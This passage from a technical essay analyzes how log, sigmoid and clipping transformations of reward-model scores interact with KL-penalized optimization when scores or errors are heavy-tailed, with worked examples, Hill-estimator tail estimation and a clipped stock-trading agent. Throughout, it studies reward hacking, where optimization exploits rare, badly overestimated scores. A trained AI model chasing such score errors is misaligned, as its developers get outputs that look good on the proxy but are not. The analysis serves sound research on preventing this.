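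A root can also be enough for the stretched exponential. If θ is 1/2, a square root gives an exponential tail and a cube root gives exp(−y^1.5), which is lighter than any exponential. Zhang and colleagues use the same exponent to measure tail weight, where 2 corresponds to normal-like tails, 1 to exponential tails and anything below 1 to heavy tails. Taking the k-th root of a score multiplies this exponent by k.

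A power law is too heavy to fit anywhere on the scale, and taking a root of the score doesn't change that. U^(1/k) exceeds y when U exceeds y^k, which has probability y^(−ka), so the root also follows a power law. With a = 2, the tenth root has index 20. Its tail is still heavy, and for scores without an upper limit the penalized objective is still infinite at every β. The tail might look harmless in practice because scores above 10 have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, far smaller than under the exponential distribution with mean 1.

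Some tails are so heavy that they stay heavy after taking the logarithm. For example, if P(U > x) = 1/log x for x > e, then log U has a power-law tail with index 1, and its mean is infinite.

### The smallest workable penalty

With log U as the reward, exp(log U/β) equals U^(1/β), so the formula for the penalized optimum becomes

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · U(y)^(1/β) / Z, where Z = E₀[U^(1/β)].

When a = 2 and β = 0.5, an output that scores ten times as high as another gets a hundred times the weight, but scores ten times as high are a hundred times as rare. These effects cancel exactly, so scores between 1 and 10 contribute as much to Z as scores between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so Z is infinite. At a smaller β, each range contributes more than the one before it.

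In general, Z equals a/(a − 1/β) when 1/β < a and is infinite otherwise. An optimum therefore exists only if β > 1/a, which means β > 0.5 when a = 2. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives the general condition that E₀[exp(r/β)] must be finite for a reward r.

*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) adds a condition that matters only at the threshold. For the policy in the formula to attain the best value of the objective, the average of |r| · exp(r/β) under the base policy should also be finite. For a tail proportional to x^(−a)/(log x)², Z is finite at β = 1/a but this second average is not, so policies can come arbitrarily close to the best value but none reaches it.

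When β is above the threshold, U also has a power-law tail under the optimized policy, but with the smaller index a − 1/β. Optimization makes the tail of the original score heavier, as the table shows for a = 2.

| β | Tail index of U | Median of U | Average of log U | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.31 |
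| 0.6 | 0.33 | 8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 47 million | 25.5 | 46 |

The optimum deteriorates sharply as β approaches 0.5. Reducing β from 2 to 1 hardly changes the typical output, but reducing it from 0.6 to 0.51 multiplies the median score by about six million. At β = 1 and below, the average of U under the optimum is infinite, although the average of log U, which training maximizes, remains finite until β reaches 0.5.

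The threshold depends on how much KL divergence a higher reward requires. The smallest KL divergence that raises the average of log U to m is am − 1 − log(am) nats, so when m is large, each additional unit of reward requires about a more nats. The penalty subtracts β for each nat, or about βa for each unit of reward. If βa is less than 1, each further unit adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, so the penalized objective increases without limit.

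The logarithm is still an improvement on the original score, for which the divergence needed per extra unit falls toward zero. After the logarithm, it settles at *a* nats, so a policy with a high average reward has to diverge a long way. A developer can therefore bound the average reward by holding the divergence at a fixed target, but has to know *a* if fixing β instead.

The threshold also depends on how the developer scales the reward. If the reward is c · log U, an optimum requires β > c/a. Switching from natural logarithms to base 10 divides every reward by 2.3, which lowers the threshold for a = 2 from 0.5 to 0.22. This has the same effect on the policy as keeping natural logarithms and multiplying β by 2.3.

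A real model has a finite set of outputs, so an optimum always exists, but it may not be useful. Suppose the power law with index 2 stops at one billion and β is 0.25. Half of the optimized policy's outputs then score above 700 million, and the divergence is about 39 nats. When β is below the threshold, the largest available score determines the result, much as it did before the logarithm.

The threshold also rules out the limit in Theorem 4, where β goes to zero. Theorem 6 doesn't cover an error with this exponential tail either, because with a = 2 the ratio P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) stays at e^(−2), about 0.135, instead of going to zero.

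### Estimating the threshold

Statisticians who study extreme events have long used the logarithm to measure tails. Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, proposed estimating a tail from the largest observations alone, without assuming a form for the rest of the distribution. The Hill estimator uses the same derivation. Under a power law, U/t again has the tail x^(−a) among outputs whose score exceeds a level t, so log(U/t) is exponential with mean 1/a, and the average of these log excesses estimates 1/a.

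Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, write the estimator for the k largest observations as

H = (1/k) · [log(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + … + log(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)],

where X₁ is the largest observation, X₂ the next largest, and so on. Suppose the five highest scores in a sample are 30, 17, 13, 11 and 10. The log excesses of the first four over 10 are 1.10, 0.53, 0.26 and 0.10. Their average is 0.50, so the estimated tail index is 2.

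If a developer plans to use log U as a reward, 1/a is also the threshold that β has to exceed, so applying the Hill estimator to the base policy's scores estimates that threshold directly. The estimator needs a decent number of large scores. Aban and Meerschaert cite a result that the standard error of the estimated index is roughly a/√k, so a hundred log excesses give an error of about 10%, and the four in the example give 50%.

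The harder problem is choosing k. In theory, k should grow with the sample size but shrink as a fraction of it, which leaves many possible choices. Analysts usually plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch. This works well for data from an exact power law, but for 5,000 draws from a much heavier-tailed distribution, Drees and colleagues remark that "one would have to be paranormal" to read the true value off the plot. They recommend drawing a second plot with k on a logarithmic scale, which gives more room to the most extreme observations. *Exponentiated Generalized Pareto Distribution* (2017) traces the difficulty to the estimator's derivation, because the estimator performs worse the further the logarithms of the data are from being exponentially distributed.

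The Hill estimator also can't establish that a tail follows a power law. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) warns that it returns a positive number whatever the distribution, and gives the example of a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2.8. The logarithm is normal, so there is no threshold for β. Yet the average log excess among the top 1% of values is about 0.95, which suggests a power law with an index near 1 and a threshold near 0.95. The estimate falls to about 0.67 among the top 0.01%, but seeing this requires a large sample.

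Kwa and colleagues drew Hill plots for the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. On strings of random tokens, the estimate was about 0.20 for the higher scores and fluctuated for the lower ones. They judged this plot consistent with a light tail, although an estimate of 0.20 would by itself indicate a power law with index 5. On text written by Llama 2 7B, the estimate never stabilized, and they concluded that the plot gave no evidence of a heavy tail.

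The Hill estimator is difficult to apply to reward models because it depends on ratios between scores. Training a reward model on comparisons uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to the five scores in the example changes the estimated index from 2 to about 15, although adding a constant doesn't change the index of the underlying tail. Aban and Meerschaert developed a version of the estimator that such shifts don't affect, and it seems the better choice for scores with an arbitrary zero.

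### A second logarithm

If β has to be smaller than 1/a, a developer can take another logarithm. Since log U starts at 0, where a logarithm is minus infinity, add 1 first and let W = log(1 + log U). Then

P(W > w) = P(log U > e^w − 1) = exp(−a(e^w − 1)).

This tail is lighter than every exponential. The optimized policy weights outputs by (1 + log U)^(1/β), and this weight has a finite average for every β above zero because log U is exponential and so has finite moments of every order. The ratio of P(W > w + 1) to P(W > w) also goes to zero as w grows, which is the condition an error would have to meet for Theorem 6 to apply.

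The second logarithm also stops optimization from thickening the tail of the original score. Any power of 1 + log U eventually grows more slowly than any power of U, so U keeps its tail index of 2 under the optimized policy. With β = 0.1, far below the threshold for log U, the average of log U under the optimized policy is about 4.5, which corresponds to a score of about 90.

The drawback is that the reward, W, increases very slowly at large scores. W reaches 1 at a score of about 5.6, 2 at about 600, 3 at about 194 million, and 4 at about 2 × 10²³. Doubling a score always adds 0.69 to log U, but it adds only 0.12 to W when the score goes from 100 to 200, and 0.05 when it goes from one million to two million.

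Taking the square root of the logarithm is a milder remedy. The probability that √(log U) exceeds y is exp(−ay²), a tail like the normal distribution's, so an optimum again exists at every β.

The rewards differ in which gambles they make worthwhile. Suppose an agent can either score 100 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of scoring 10 and some larger prize. If the reward is U, the gamble is worth taking when the prize exceeds 190. The prize must exceed 1,000 with log U, about 2,200 with √(log U), and nearly 5,000 with W. If the scores are accurate and the developer cares about their average, each step toward a lighter tail makes the agent refuse more gambles that it ought to take.

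### Zero and negative scores

The power law in these examples starts at 1, so log U is never negative. Many real scores can be zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If 1% of the base policy's outputs score exactly 0, the average of log U is minus infinity for the base policy and for any other policy that ever produces one of these outputs. The formula for the optimum gives these outputs no weight, which adds only 0.01 nats to the KL divergence from the base policy. However, a training run has to compute a reward for each output it samples, and it can't use minus infinity as a reward.

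The simplest fix is to use log(1 + U), which is 0 when U is 0, close to U when U is small, and almost identical to log U when U is large. Its tail probability is (e^y − 1)^(−a), which approaches e^(−ay), so the threshold for β is still 1/a.

Adding 1 makes the unit matter. Changing U from dollars to cents adds the same constant to every value of log U, so the optimized policy stays the same. But with log(1 + U), the gap in reward between $1 and $5 is 1.10 if the developer counts in dollars and 1.60 if in cents. The unit determines which scores are small enough that log(1 + U) leaves them nearly unchanged.

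Negative scores below −1 need something else. One solution is to take the logarithm of the score's size and put the sign back:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · log(|x| + 1).

A score of 1,000 becomes 6.9, a score of −1,000 becomes −6.9, and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.095. If both tails of the score follow power laws, both become exponential.

### What DreamerV3 does with the signed logarithm

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) named symlog in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Their system, DreamerV3, learned over 150 tasks, from Atari games to collecting diamonds in Minecraft, with the same settings. It consists of a world model that predicts the results of actions, a critic that predicts the total future reward, and an actor that chooses what to do. Rewards differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and a network that learns to predict very large numbers with an ordinary squared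 loss can become unstable. Symlog avoids this without the loss of information that clipping the large targets would cause.

DreamerV3's actor never maximizes a logarithm, so it is not a precedent for training on the logarithm of a reward. Hafner and colleagues apply symlog to observations that are lists of numbers, both as inputs to the network and as targets for reconstruction. For rewards and returns, they use the inverse of symlog to space out a set of bins between about −485 million and 485 million. The network assigns a probability to each bin and predicts the probability-weighted average of the bins' values, in the original units.

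Averaging in the original units matters when a reward is random. Suppose a reward is 0 or 1,000 with equal probability. A network that learned to predict its symlog with a squared loss would predict 3.45, which converts back to 31. The bins give the correct average, 500. The actor then maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards. It divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles whenever that range exceeds 1, which keeps the scale manageable but does not make a heavy tail any lighter.

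If the reward were the symlog of the profit, the stock-trading agent from the previous section would again learn to make the losing trade, as it did with clipping. The average symlog is 2.28 for the trade that usually gains $10 but occasionally loses $10,000, and 1.79 for the one that always gains $5. An actor that compares average profits in dollars, as DreamerV3's does, would choose the trade that always gains $5.

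Later work has also treated symlog as an aid to prediction. *HarmonyDream* (2023) describes it as a fixed transformation that evens out the scale of individual numbers across tasks, and adds a method that adjusts the balance between the world model's losses during training. Combining the two improved DreamerV3's results on robot manipulation and in Minecraft. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains symlog as an encoding for DreamerV3's reward, critic and decoder. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists symlog-based prediction targets among the choices that stabilize the system's training.

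A developer who trains on log U knows that the reward has a light tail and how large β has to be. But none of the derivations involve the true value V, so they don't yet establish anything about the tail of the error, log U − V.

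## Squashing each score or squashing the average

A logarithm leaves a power-law score without an upper limit. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with the formula

σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)),

turns every score into a number between 0 and 1. It maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88, 5 to 0.993 and 10 to 0.99995. Unlike clipping, it keeps all outputs in their original order.

Developers also use the sigmoid when they fit a reward model to human comparisons. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards. In this section, the sigmoid is instead applied to the score U, and σ(U) replaces U as the training reward. As with clipping, if the true value V has no upper limit, σ(U) can underestimate it by any amount, so the error σ(U) − V has no lower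 limit.

### Where the tail goes

The distance from a squashed score to the ceiling is

1 − σ(U) = 1/(1 + e^U),

which is about e^(−U) when U is large. A squashed score therefore lies within a small distance ε of 1 when U exceeds about log(1/ε). The outputs that made up the tail of U are all still there, packed into a narrow strip below 1, and the shape of the tail determines how many of them the strip contains.

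If U is exponential with P(U > x) = e^(−λx), the share of outputs within ε of the ceiling is about ε^λ. If U follows a power law with index a, the share is about (log(1/ε))^(−a), which falls far more slowly as ε shrinks. The table gives exact shares for the three distributions used earlier.

| Distribution of U | Within 0.01 of 1 | Within 0.0001 | Within 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁴³ |
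| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Power law, tail index 2, starting at 1 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Under the power law, one output in 190 has a squashed score within a millionth of the ceiling. About 19 in a million are within 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of it.

Computers can't represent such small gaps below 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training language models, σ(u) rounds to exactly 1 for every score above about 6.2, and with 32-bit numbers it does so above about 17.3. All scores above the threshold therefore get the same output, as they would with a clip.

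### Differences between very high scores

The sigmoid makes differences between high scores too small to matter long before rounding erases them. With β = 0.1, the penalized optimum gives an output that scores 5 about 140 times the weight of one that scores 0. An output that scores 10 gets only 7% more weight than one that scores 5, and raising the score from 10 to 1,000 adds less than 0.05%, whether the extra 990 points are error or true value.

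The formula for the optimum gives a more precise account. Relative to an output at the ceiling, an output with score U has the weight

exp(−(1 − σ(U))/β) ≈ exp(−e^(−U)/β).

This weight changes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around U = log(1/β). When β = 0.001, log(1/β) is about 6.9, and the relative weight is 0.0007 two points below that score, 0.37 at it and 0.87 two points above it. Training on σ(U) with a small β is therefore roughly the same as keeping the base policy's outputs that score above log(1/β), except that the cutoff is gradual. This effective threshold rises as the penalty weakens, though only by 2.3 for each tenfold reduction in β, whereas a clip's ceiling stays where the developer set it.

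In the earlier illustration with a ceiling, an output is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and one score in a hundred contains an independent error of at least 100. With σ(U) as the reward, the penalized optimum gives these results.

| β | log(1/β) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.31 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.26 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.55 |

The good outputs, which score 5, dominate while the effective threshold is below 5. Above 5, the errors dominate, as they did with a ceiling of 6. The sigmoid limits the effect of errors much better than a ceiling of 100 does, but it works here because good outputs happen to score 5. If the developer divided every score by 100 before squashing, the good outputs would score 0.05 and the errors at least 1, so the errors would again score noticeably higher after squashing.

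Adding a constant to every score does not change the optimum for U, but adding 10 to every score before squashing puts nearly all of them on the flat part of the curve. A developer who uses a sigmoid therefore has to choose a center and a scale, which amounts to deciding which differences in score are worth learning from.

### Flat rewards and weak gradients

These are properties of the exact optimum, and a real training run may not get close to it if the reward is nearly flat. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt (the direction and size of the update it contributes) is small whenever the model's answers to that prompt have nearly equal rewards. The upper bound on the gradient's size is proportional to the 2/3 power of the rewards' standard deviation. The bound applies even if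 the average reward is far from the best available.

Suppose a model's answers to some prompt all score between 8 and 20. Their squashed scores lie between 0.99966 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.00017. The bound on the gradient is then about 200 times lower than for a prompt whose answers split evenly between rewards of 0 and 1. If the answers that score 20 really are far better, the model will learn this very slowly, but the same slowness protects it if their scores are errors.

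Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve this because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with flat rewards still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. Some training methods instead divide each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which restores the differences that the sigmoid removed, including those due to error.

Razin and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice. In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, they found many prompts with nearly constant but poor rewards, and reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to them. The rewards were flat because the models gave similarly bad answers every time, not because of a sigmoid, which the study didn't examine. Their most promising remedy was a short phase of supervised training beforehand, which made the rewards more varied. This would help less with a squashed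 reward, because answers with high scores will have nearly equal rewards however much they differ.

### Two places to put the sigmoid

So far the sigmoid has been applied to each output's score, and training has maximized the average of the results, E[σ(U)]. A developer could instead average the scores first and then squash the average, which gives σ(E[U]). Both objectives lie between 0 and 1, but only the first limits how much a rare, enormous score can affect the average.

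A policy that scores 10,000 on one in 1,000 outputs and 0 on the rest has an average score of 10, so σ(E[U]) is 0.99995, almost the maximum. The average of its squashed scores is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1, or 0.5005, almost the same as for a policy that always scores 0. An output that occurs with probability α can add at most α to E[σ(U)], whatever its score. The amount it can add to E[U] has no such limit, because σ is applied only after the scores are averaged.

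Suppose that such outputs occur once in 100 million under the base policy. Raising the rate to once in 1,000 adds only 0.0105 nats of KL divergence. With β = 1, the two penalized objectives are as follows.

| Policy | σ(E[U]) − KL | E[σ(U)] − KL |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 once in 1,000 outputs | 0.99 | 0.49 |

With the sigmoid outside the average, this policy nearly doubles the objective. With the sigmoid inside, its tiny gain doesn't pay for the divergence.

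Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent pursues several goals at once, have long distinguished these two objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which the utility is the product of two quantities. One policy collects 50% more of each quantity on average than another, but never collects both in the same episode. It scores higher if the averages are multiplied, but its product is zero in every episode. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same framework to unify single-objective and multi-objective problems. For a linear utility, as *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes, it makes no difference whether the utility is applied before or after averaging, but for a nonlinear one the order can change which policy is best.

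That paper also distinguishes a third option, applying the utility to every individual reward and adding up the results. In RLHF a finished text gets one score, so this is the same as squashing each output's score, but the two differ for an agent that earns rewards over many steps. An agent that earns 10 in one step and nothing in the next nine has the same total as one that earns 1 in each of ten steps. Squashing the totals leaves them equal, while adding up the squashed rewards gives 5.5 for the first agent and 7.3 for the second.

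If the scores are accurate, whether to squash or average first depends on what the designers care about. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses the example of choosing a medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own outcome and not the average over patients, which calls for applying the utility to each outcome before averaging. A charity that needs a certain total from many fundraising letters has a reason to average first, because one huge donation can make up for a thousand letters that raise nothing. But if the score can be wrong by a huge amount, averaging first also lets a huge donation that was never made offset those letters in the average.

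### Why squashing the average backfires

Kwa and colleagues warn about this second order. They argue that if training maximizes a bounded function of the average score with a KL penalty, all near-optimal policies have a true value close to the base policy's. Their formula contains what must be a misprint. It adds the KL divergence to σ(E[U]), with no coefficient, where a penalty should be subtracted. Taken literally, it would reward the policy for moving away from the base policy. A policy that always produced one text with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would earn 230 for its divergence, while the sigmoid can never contribute more than 1. The explanation they give, that it pays to make the divergence go to zero, makes sense only with a minus sign, and they subtract β times the divergence elsewhere in the paper. The intended objective is therefore

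σ(E[U]) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The missing β is harmless, since the argument works for any positive value.

The objective can't exceed 1, because the sigmoid is below 1 and the divergence is never negative. If the score is heavy-tailed, Theorems 1 and 3 provide policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence, so the objective can approach 1. If a policy's objective is within δ of 1, its penalty is at most δ, so its divergence is at most δ/β. As δ shrinks, the divergence goes to zero, and Theorem 2 implies that the gain in a light-tailed true value goes to zero too.

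For example, the construction behind Theorem 1 raised the mean of a power law from 2 to about 22 with a KL divergence of 0.0013 nats from the base policy. With β = 1, that policy's objective is about 0.9987. Any policy that matches it must also stay within about 0.0013 nats of the base policy. If the true value V is standard normal under the base policy, a divergence that small can raise its average by at most 0.05. Raising the average by 1 takes at least 0.5 nats, which caps the objective at 0.5, so a policy that achieves this scores lower than one that barely changes the true value.

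Squashing the average is worse than leaving the score alone. With the unsquashed score, a policy that diverges further might still rank higher, but squashing the average removes the reward for diverging further, so only the useless policies remain near the top of the ranking. The same effect appears in each training step, because the gradient of σ(E[U]) is the gradient of E[U] multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid at the current average. When the average reaches 5, that slope is about 1/150, which changes the direction of training as much as making the KL penalty 150 times as strong. The individual scores keep their proportions, so an output that scores 10,000 still counts a thousand times as much as one that scores 10.

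As with Theorem 1, training may never find these policies. The argument also relies on KL divergence increasing very little when rare outputs become much more likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence of an order above 1 keeps the average score bounded for some heavy tails, such as stretched exponentials, but their result does not extend to power laws. In the example where a chance of 10⁻⁸ rises to one in 1,000, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats, over 400 times the KL divergence.

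### A limit on how much any output can gain

Bounding each output's reward does provide a guarantee, and it needs no assumption about the error. Suppose the rewards r(y) all lie in an interval of width R. In the formula for the optimum,

πᵦ(y)/π₀(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

the numerator is at most exp(r_max/β), and Z, being an average, is at least exp(r_min/β). So

πᵦ(y)/π₀(y) ≤ e^(R/β).

The same reasoning shows that no output's probability falls by more than this factor. Wang and colleagues state both limits for rewards between 0 and 1.

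Let h(y) be any harm that is never negative, such as the money an output loses for its user. Since each output's probability grows by at most a factor of e^(R/β), the expected harm does too. This bound holds however wrong the scores are and however their errors relate to the true value. The harm can be heavy-tailed, as long as its average under the base policy is finite.

For a sigmoid reward, R is 1, so the factor is 2.7 with β = 1 and about 22,000 with β = 0.1. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives the example of a machine whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the base policy would cause a crash once in a million outputs, the optimum with β = 1 does so at most 2.7 times in a million. With β = 0.1, the guarantee allows a crash in up to 2.2% of outputs. If the base rate is above one in 22,000,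 the bound at β = 0.1 exceeds 1 and rules nothing out.

The limit that gives the strong guarantee at β = 1 also restricts good outputs. An answer that the base policy gives 10% of the time can be given at most 27% of the time. In the illustration above, the average true value reached only 0.77 at β = 1, compared with 4.31 at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their study of how fast a system can learn its rewards. Their guarantee for a simple learner that always samples from its current estimate of the optimum contains the factor e^(2/β), and it beats their alternative only when the penalty is strong enough.

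Still, e^(R/β) is a worst case, nearly reached when almost all of the base policy's outputs get the lowest possible reward and a very rare disaster gets the highest. Usually Z is much larger than its minimum, so the actual limit is much lower. In the illustration, the optimum with β = 0.1 makes no output more than 9.2 times as likely. With β = 0.01 the factor is 16, although e^(1/β) is about 10⁴³. A developer can estimate Z by sampling from the base policy and averaging exp(r/β). This gives a more useful limit than the general formula if the sample includes enough of the outputs that contribute most to the average.

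The guarantee also covers only the exact optimum. A policy whose objective falls short of the maximum by δ has a KL divergence of δ/β from the optimum, and a small divergence doesn't prevent a rare output from becoming much more common. With β = 1, a policy with a shortfall of about 0.01 can produce an output once in 1,000 samples even if that output's probability under the optimum is 10⁻⁸. When each output's score is squashed, this change lowers the objective, so training doesn't push toward it, but when the sigmoid is applied to the average instead, the same change is almost the best one available.

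## Measuring the true value on a different scale

So far, the error of a transformed score has been g(U) − V, with the true value V on its original scale. Under this definition, transforming even a perfect score can create large errors. Suppose U equals V for every output, and V follows the power law with index 2 that starts at 1. If the training reward is log U, its error is log V − V. An output worth 100 earns a reward of 4.6, so the error is about −95. The reward underestimates one output in 10,000 by more than 95 and one in a million by more than 993.

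The error was zero before the logarithm was applied, so the logarithm alone created this heavy left tail. The reward still ranks every output correctly. A change of units can have a similar effect. If a perfect score is in cents and the true value is in dollars, then U = 100V and the error is 99V, which has a heavy right tail even though maximizing U is the same as maximizing V. The tail of an error is not very informative unless the score and the true value are on comparable scales.

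### The same transformation on both sides

The obvious repair is to transform the true value too and define the error as g(U) − g(V). For a perfect score this is zero, whatever g is. For an imperfect one, suppose that g never reverses the order of two values and never stretches the distance between them, so that

|g(U) − g(V)| ≤ |U − V|.

The new error is then never larger in magnitude than the old one and never has the opposite sign, so neither tail can be heavier than before.

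Clipping has both properties, and so does the sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4. The natural logarithm has a slope of 1/x, so it has both properties for values of at least 1 but stretches the distances between smaller values. For example, 0.001 and 0.01 are 0.009 apart, but their logarithms are 2.3 apart.

The table gives four versions of the error for three outputs.

| Output | U − V | log U − V | log U − log V | σ(U) − σ(V) |
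|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100, U = 100 | 0 | −95.4 | 0 | 0 |
| V = 10, U = 1,000 | 990 | −3.1 | 4.6 | 0.00005 |
| V = 1, U = 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.26 |

If we take the logarithm of only the score, the output whose score was exactly right ends up with the largest error, and an overestimate of 990 becomes an underestimate of 3.1. Taking the logarithm of the true value as well removes both problems.

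Applying a sigmoid to both the proxy and the true value keeps the error below 1, but only because both numbers then lie between 0 and 1. The error from giving a score of 1,000 to an output worth 10 becomes negligible, thousands of times smaller than the error from giving a score of 5 to an output worth 1. In the extreme case, a function g that maps everything to zero reduces every error to zero. A small error on the new scale is reassuring only if the designers care about g(V).

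### Errors that multiply the value

The logarithmic scale is the natural one for some errors. A website that estimates house prices is more likely to be wrong by a percentage than by a fixed number of dollars. An estimate that is 10% too high is off by $50,000 for a $500,000 house and by $1 million for a $10 million house. On a logarithmic scale, both errors are 0.095.

In general, let U = V · M, where M is a random factor independent of V. The ordinary error is V · (M − 1), which grows with V and so isn't independent of it. If V has a power-law tail and M has a much lighter one, this error has a power-law tail with the same index as V. But log U = log V + log M, so the error on the logarithmic scale is log M, which is independent of V and normally distributed if M is lognormal.

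These conditions satisfy Theorem 6, so selecting outputs with ever higher scores raises the average of log V without limit. Suppose V follows the power law with index 2 and log M is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so that scores are often off by a factor of about 1.6. Outputs that score at least 1,000 are then worth about 1,370 on average, compared with 2,000 if the score were perfect. Strong selection works well here even though the ordinary error U − V has a power-law tail. Theorem 5 doesn't rule this out, because it requires an error that is independent of V and has a much heavier tail.

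However, if M follows a power law, log M is exponential, which is barely light-tailed. Suppose M has index 1.5 and V has index 4, both starting at 1. No matter how strict the selection is, the average of log V rises from 0.25 to at most 0.4, and the average of V from 1.33 to at most 1.67. Nearly all of the highest scores come from a huge M, and taking logarithms doesn't change which outputs have the highest scores.

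### What the average of a logarithm leaves out

Measuring the true value as g(V) has a drawback, because any guarantee then concerns E[g(V)] instead of E[V], and the two can rank policies differently. Suppose policy A always produces outputs worth 10, while policy B produces outputs worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 1,000 with probability 0.1. Policy B has the higher E[V] (100.9 versus 10), but if g is the base-10 logarithm, policy A has the higher E[g(V)] (1 versus 0.3).

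| Policy | Average of log₁₀ V | Average of V |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0.3 | 100.9 |

Training on the logarithm favors A, and training on the value itself favors B. Neither score contains any error, so the choice between them depends only on what the designers want. If the outputs are donations that add up, B is ten times better. If each output multiplies an investor's savings by the number shown, A is better in the long run. After a hundred rounds, A has multiplied the savings by 10¹⁰⁰, and B typically by about 10³⁰.

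A guarantee about the average logarithm also gives a lower limit on the ordinary average. By Jensen's inequality, E[V] is at least 10 to the power E[log₁₀ V], so if the average of log₁₀ V is 3, the average of V is at least 1,000. But this limit can be far too low. For policy B it is 2, about a fiftieth of the actual average, so a developer who maximizes the logarithm could reject much better policies without noticing.

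The sigmoid doesn't provide even this much when large losses are possible. If V is 5 with probability 0.99 and −10,000 with probability 0.01, the average of V is about −95, but the average of σ(V) is 0.983, the same as for a policy whose outputs are always worth about 4.

### Different scales for score and value

Often the designers have some scale h for the true value that doesn't match the transformation g that they apply to the score. The error is then g(U) − h(V), which splits into two parts:

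g(U) − h(V) = [g(U) − g(V)] + [g(V) − h(V)].

The first part comes from mistakes in the score. The second is the mismatch between the scales, which remains even if the score is perfect. A developer can calculate this mismatch by setting U equal to V. If the developer clips the score at c and the true value stops rising at d, the mismatch is at most the distance between c and d. If h has no upper limit and g does, the mismatch has no upper limit.

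Mismatches also arise when one model learns several tasks and the developers scale each task's reward separately. Under the formula for the penalized optimum, dividing a task's scores by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its KL penalty by 10. If the developers value a dollar equally on every task, the model will learn too little from the tasks with the largest divisors.

Different ceilings have a similar effect. Even with a perfect score, strong optimization achieves far more on a task with a high ceiling than on one with a low ceiling, though both tasks may allow the same outputs.

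A developer might also subtract a reference level, such as the score of a standard answer to the same question. This changes nothing if the reward isn't clipped, because every answer to the question loses the same amount, but with clipping it moves the ceiling. If the reward is U minus the reference score, clipped at 5, the ceiling for U is 5 above the reference score. If the reward model overestimates the standard answer by 100, the ceiling also rises by 100, perhaps to a level that only large errors can reach. If it underestimates the standard answer by 100, almost every answer may reach the ceiling, and the model being trained learns nothing from the question.

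### The clipped trader

Clipping can change the goal even when the score is perfect, as with the stock-trading agent that Kwa and colleagues describe. The firm wants profit and can measure it exactly, so U = V. Profits and losses both have heavy tails, so clipping the profit on each trade to between −10 and 10 gives the error between the clipped score and V two heavy tails on the firm's own scale.

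Such an agent accepts a rare, ruinous loss, as in the earlier examples, and it also refuses rare, large gains. A trade that loses $1 with probability 0.99 and gains $1,000 with probability 0.01 makes about $9 on average. Its average clipped reward is −0.89, so the agent learns to avoid the trade.

The size of a bet hardly affects this reward either. Above $10, the reward depends only on whether each trade makes or loses money. If the agent wins its stake with probability 0.6 and loses it otherwise, the average reward is 2 whether the stake is $10 or $10 million. Losing $10,000 in a single trade lowers the total reward by 10, while losing the same amount over a thousand $10 trades lowers it by 10,000.

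One could define the true value as clipped profit, which would make the error zero. But that would describe the firm correctly only if it minded losing $10,000 no more than losing $10. Kwa and colleagues conclude that transforming a reward can itself introduce a misspecification. They say a transformation may do no harm when, unlike in the trader's case, the reward isn't what the designers ultimately want, and they cite the clipped rewards used in Atari research.

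### Clipped rewards in Atari games

The practice goes back to the first deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play games from screen pixels. The network predicts the total future reward of each action, with later rewards counting for less, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven games with the same architecture and settings for each. It outperformed earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three.

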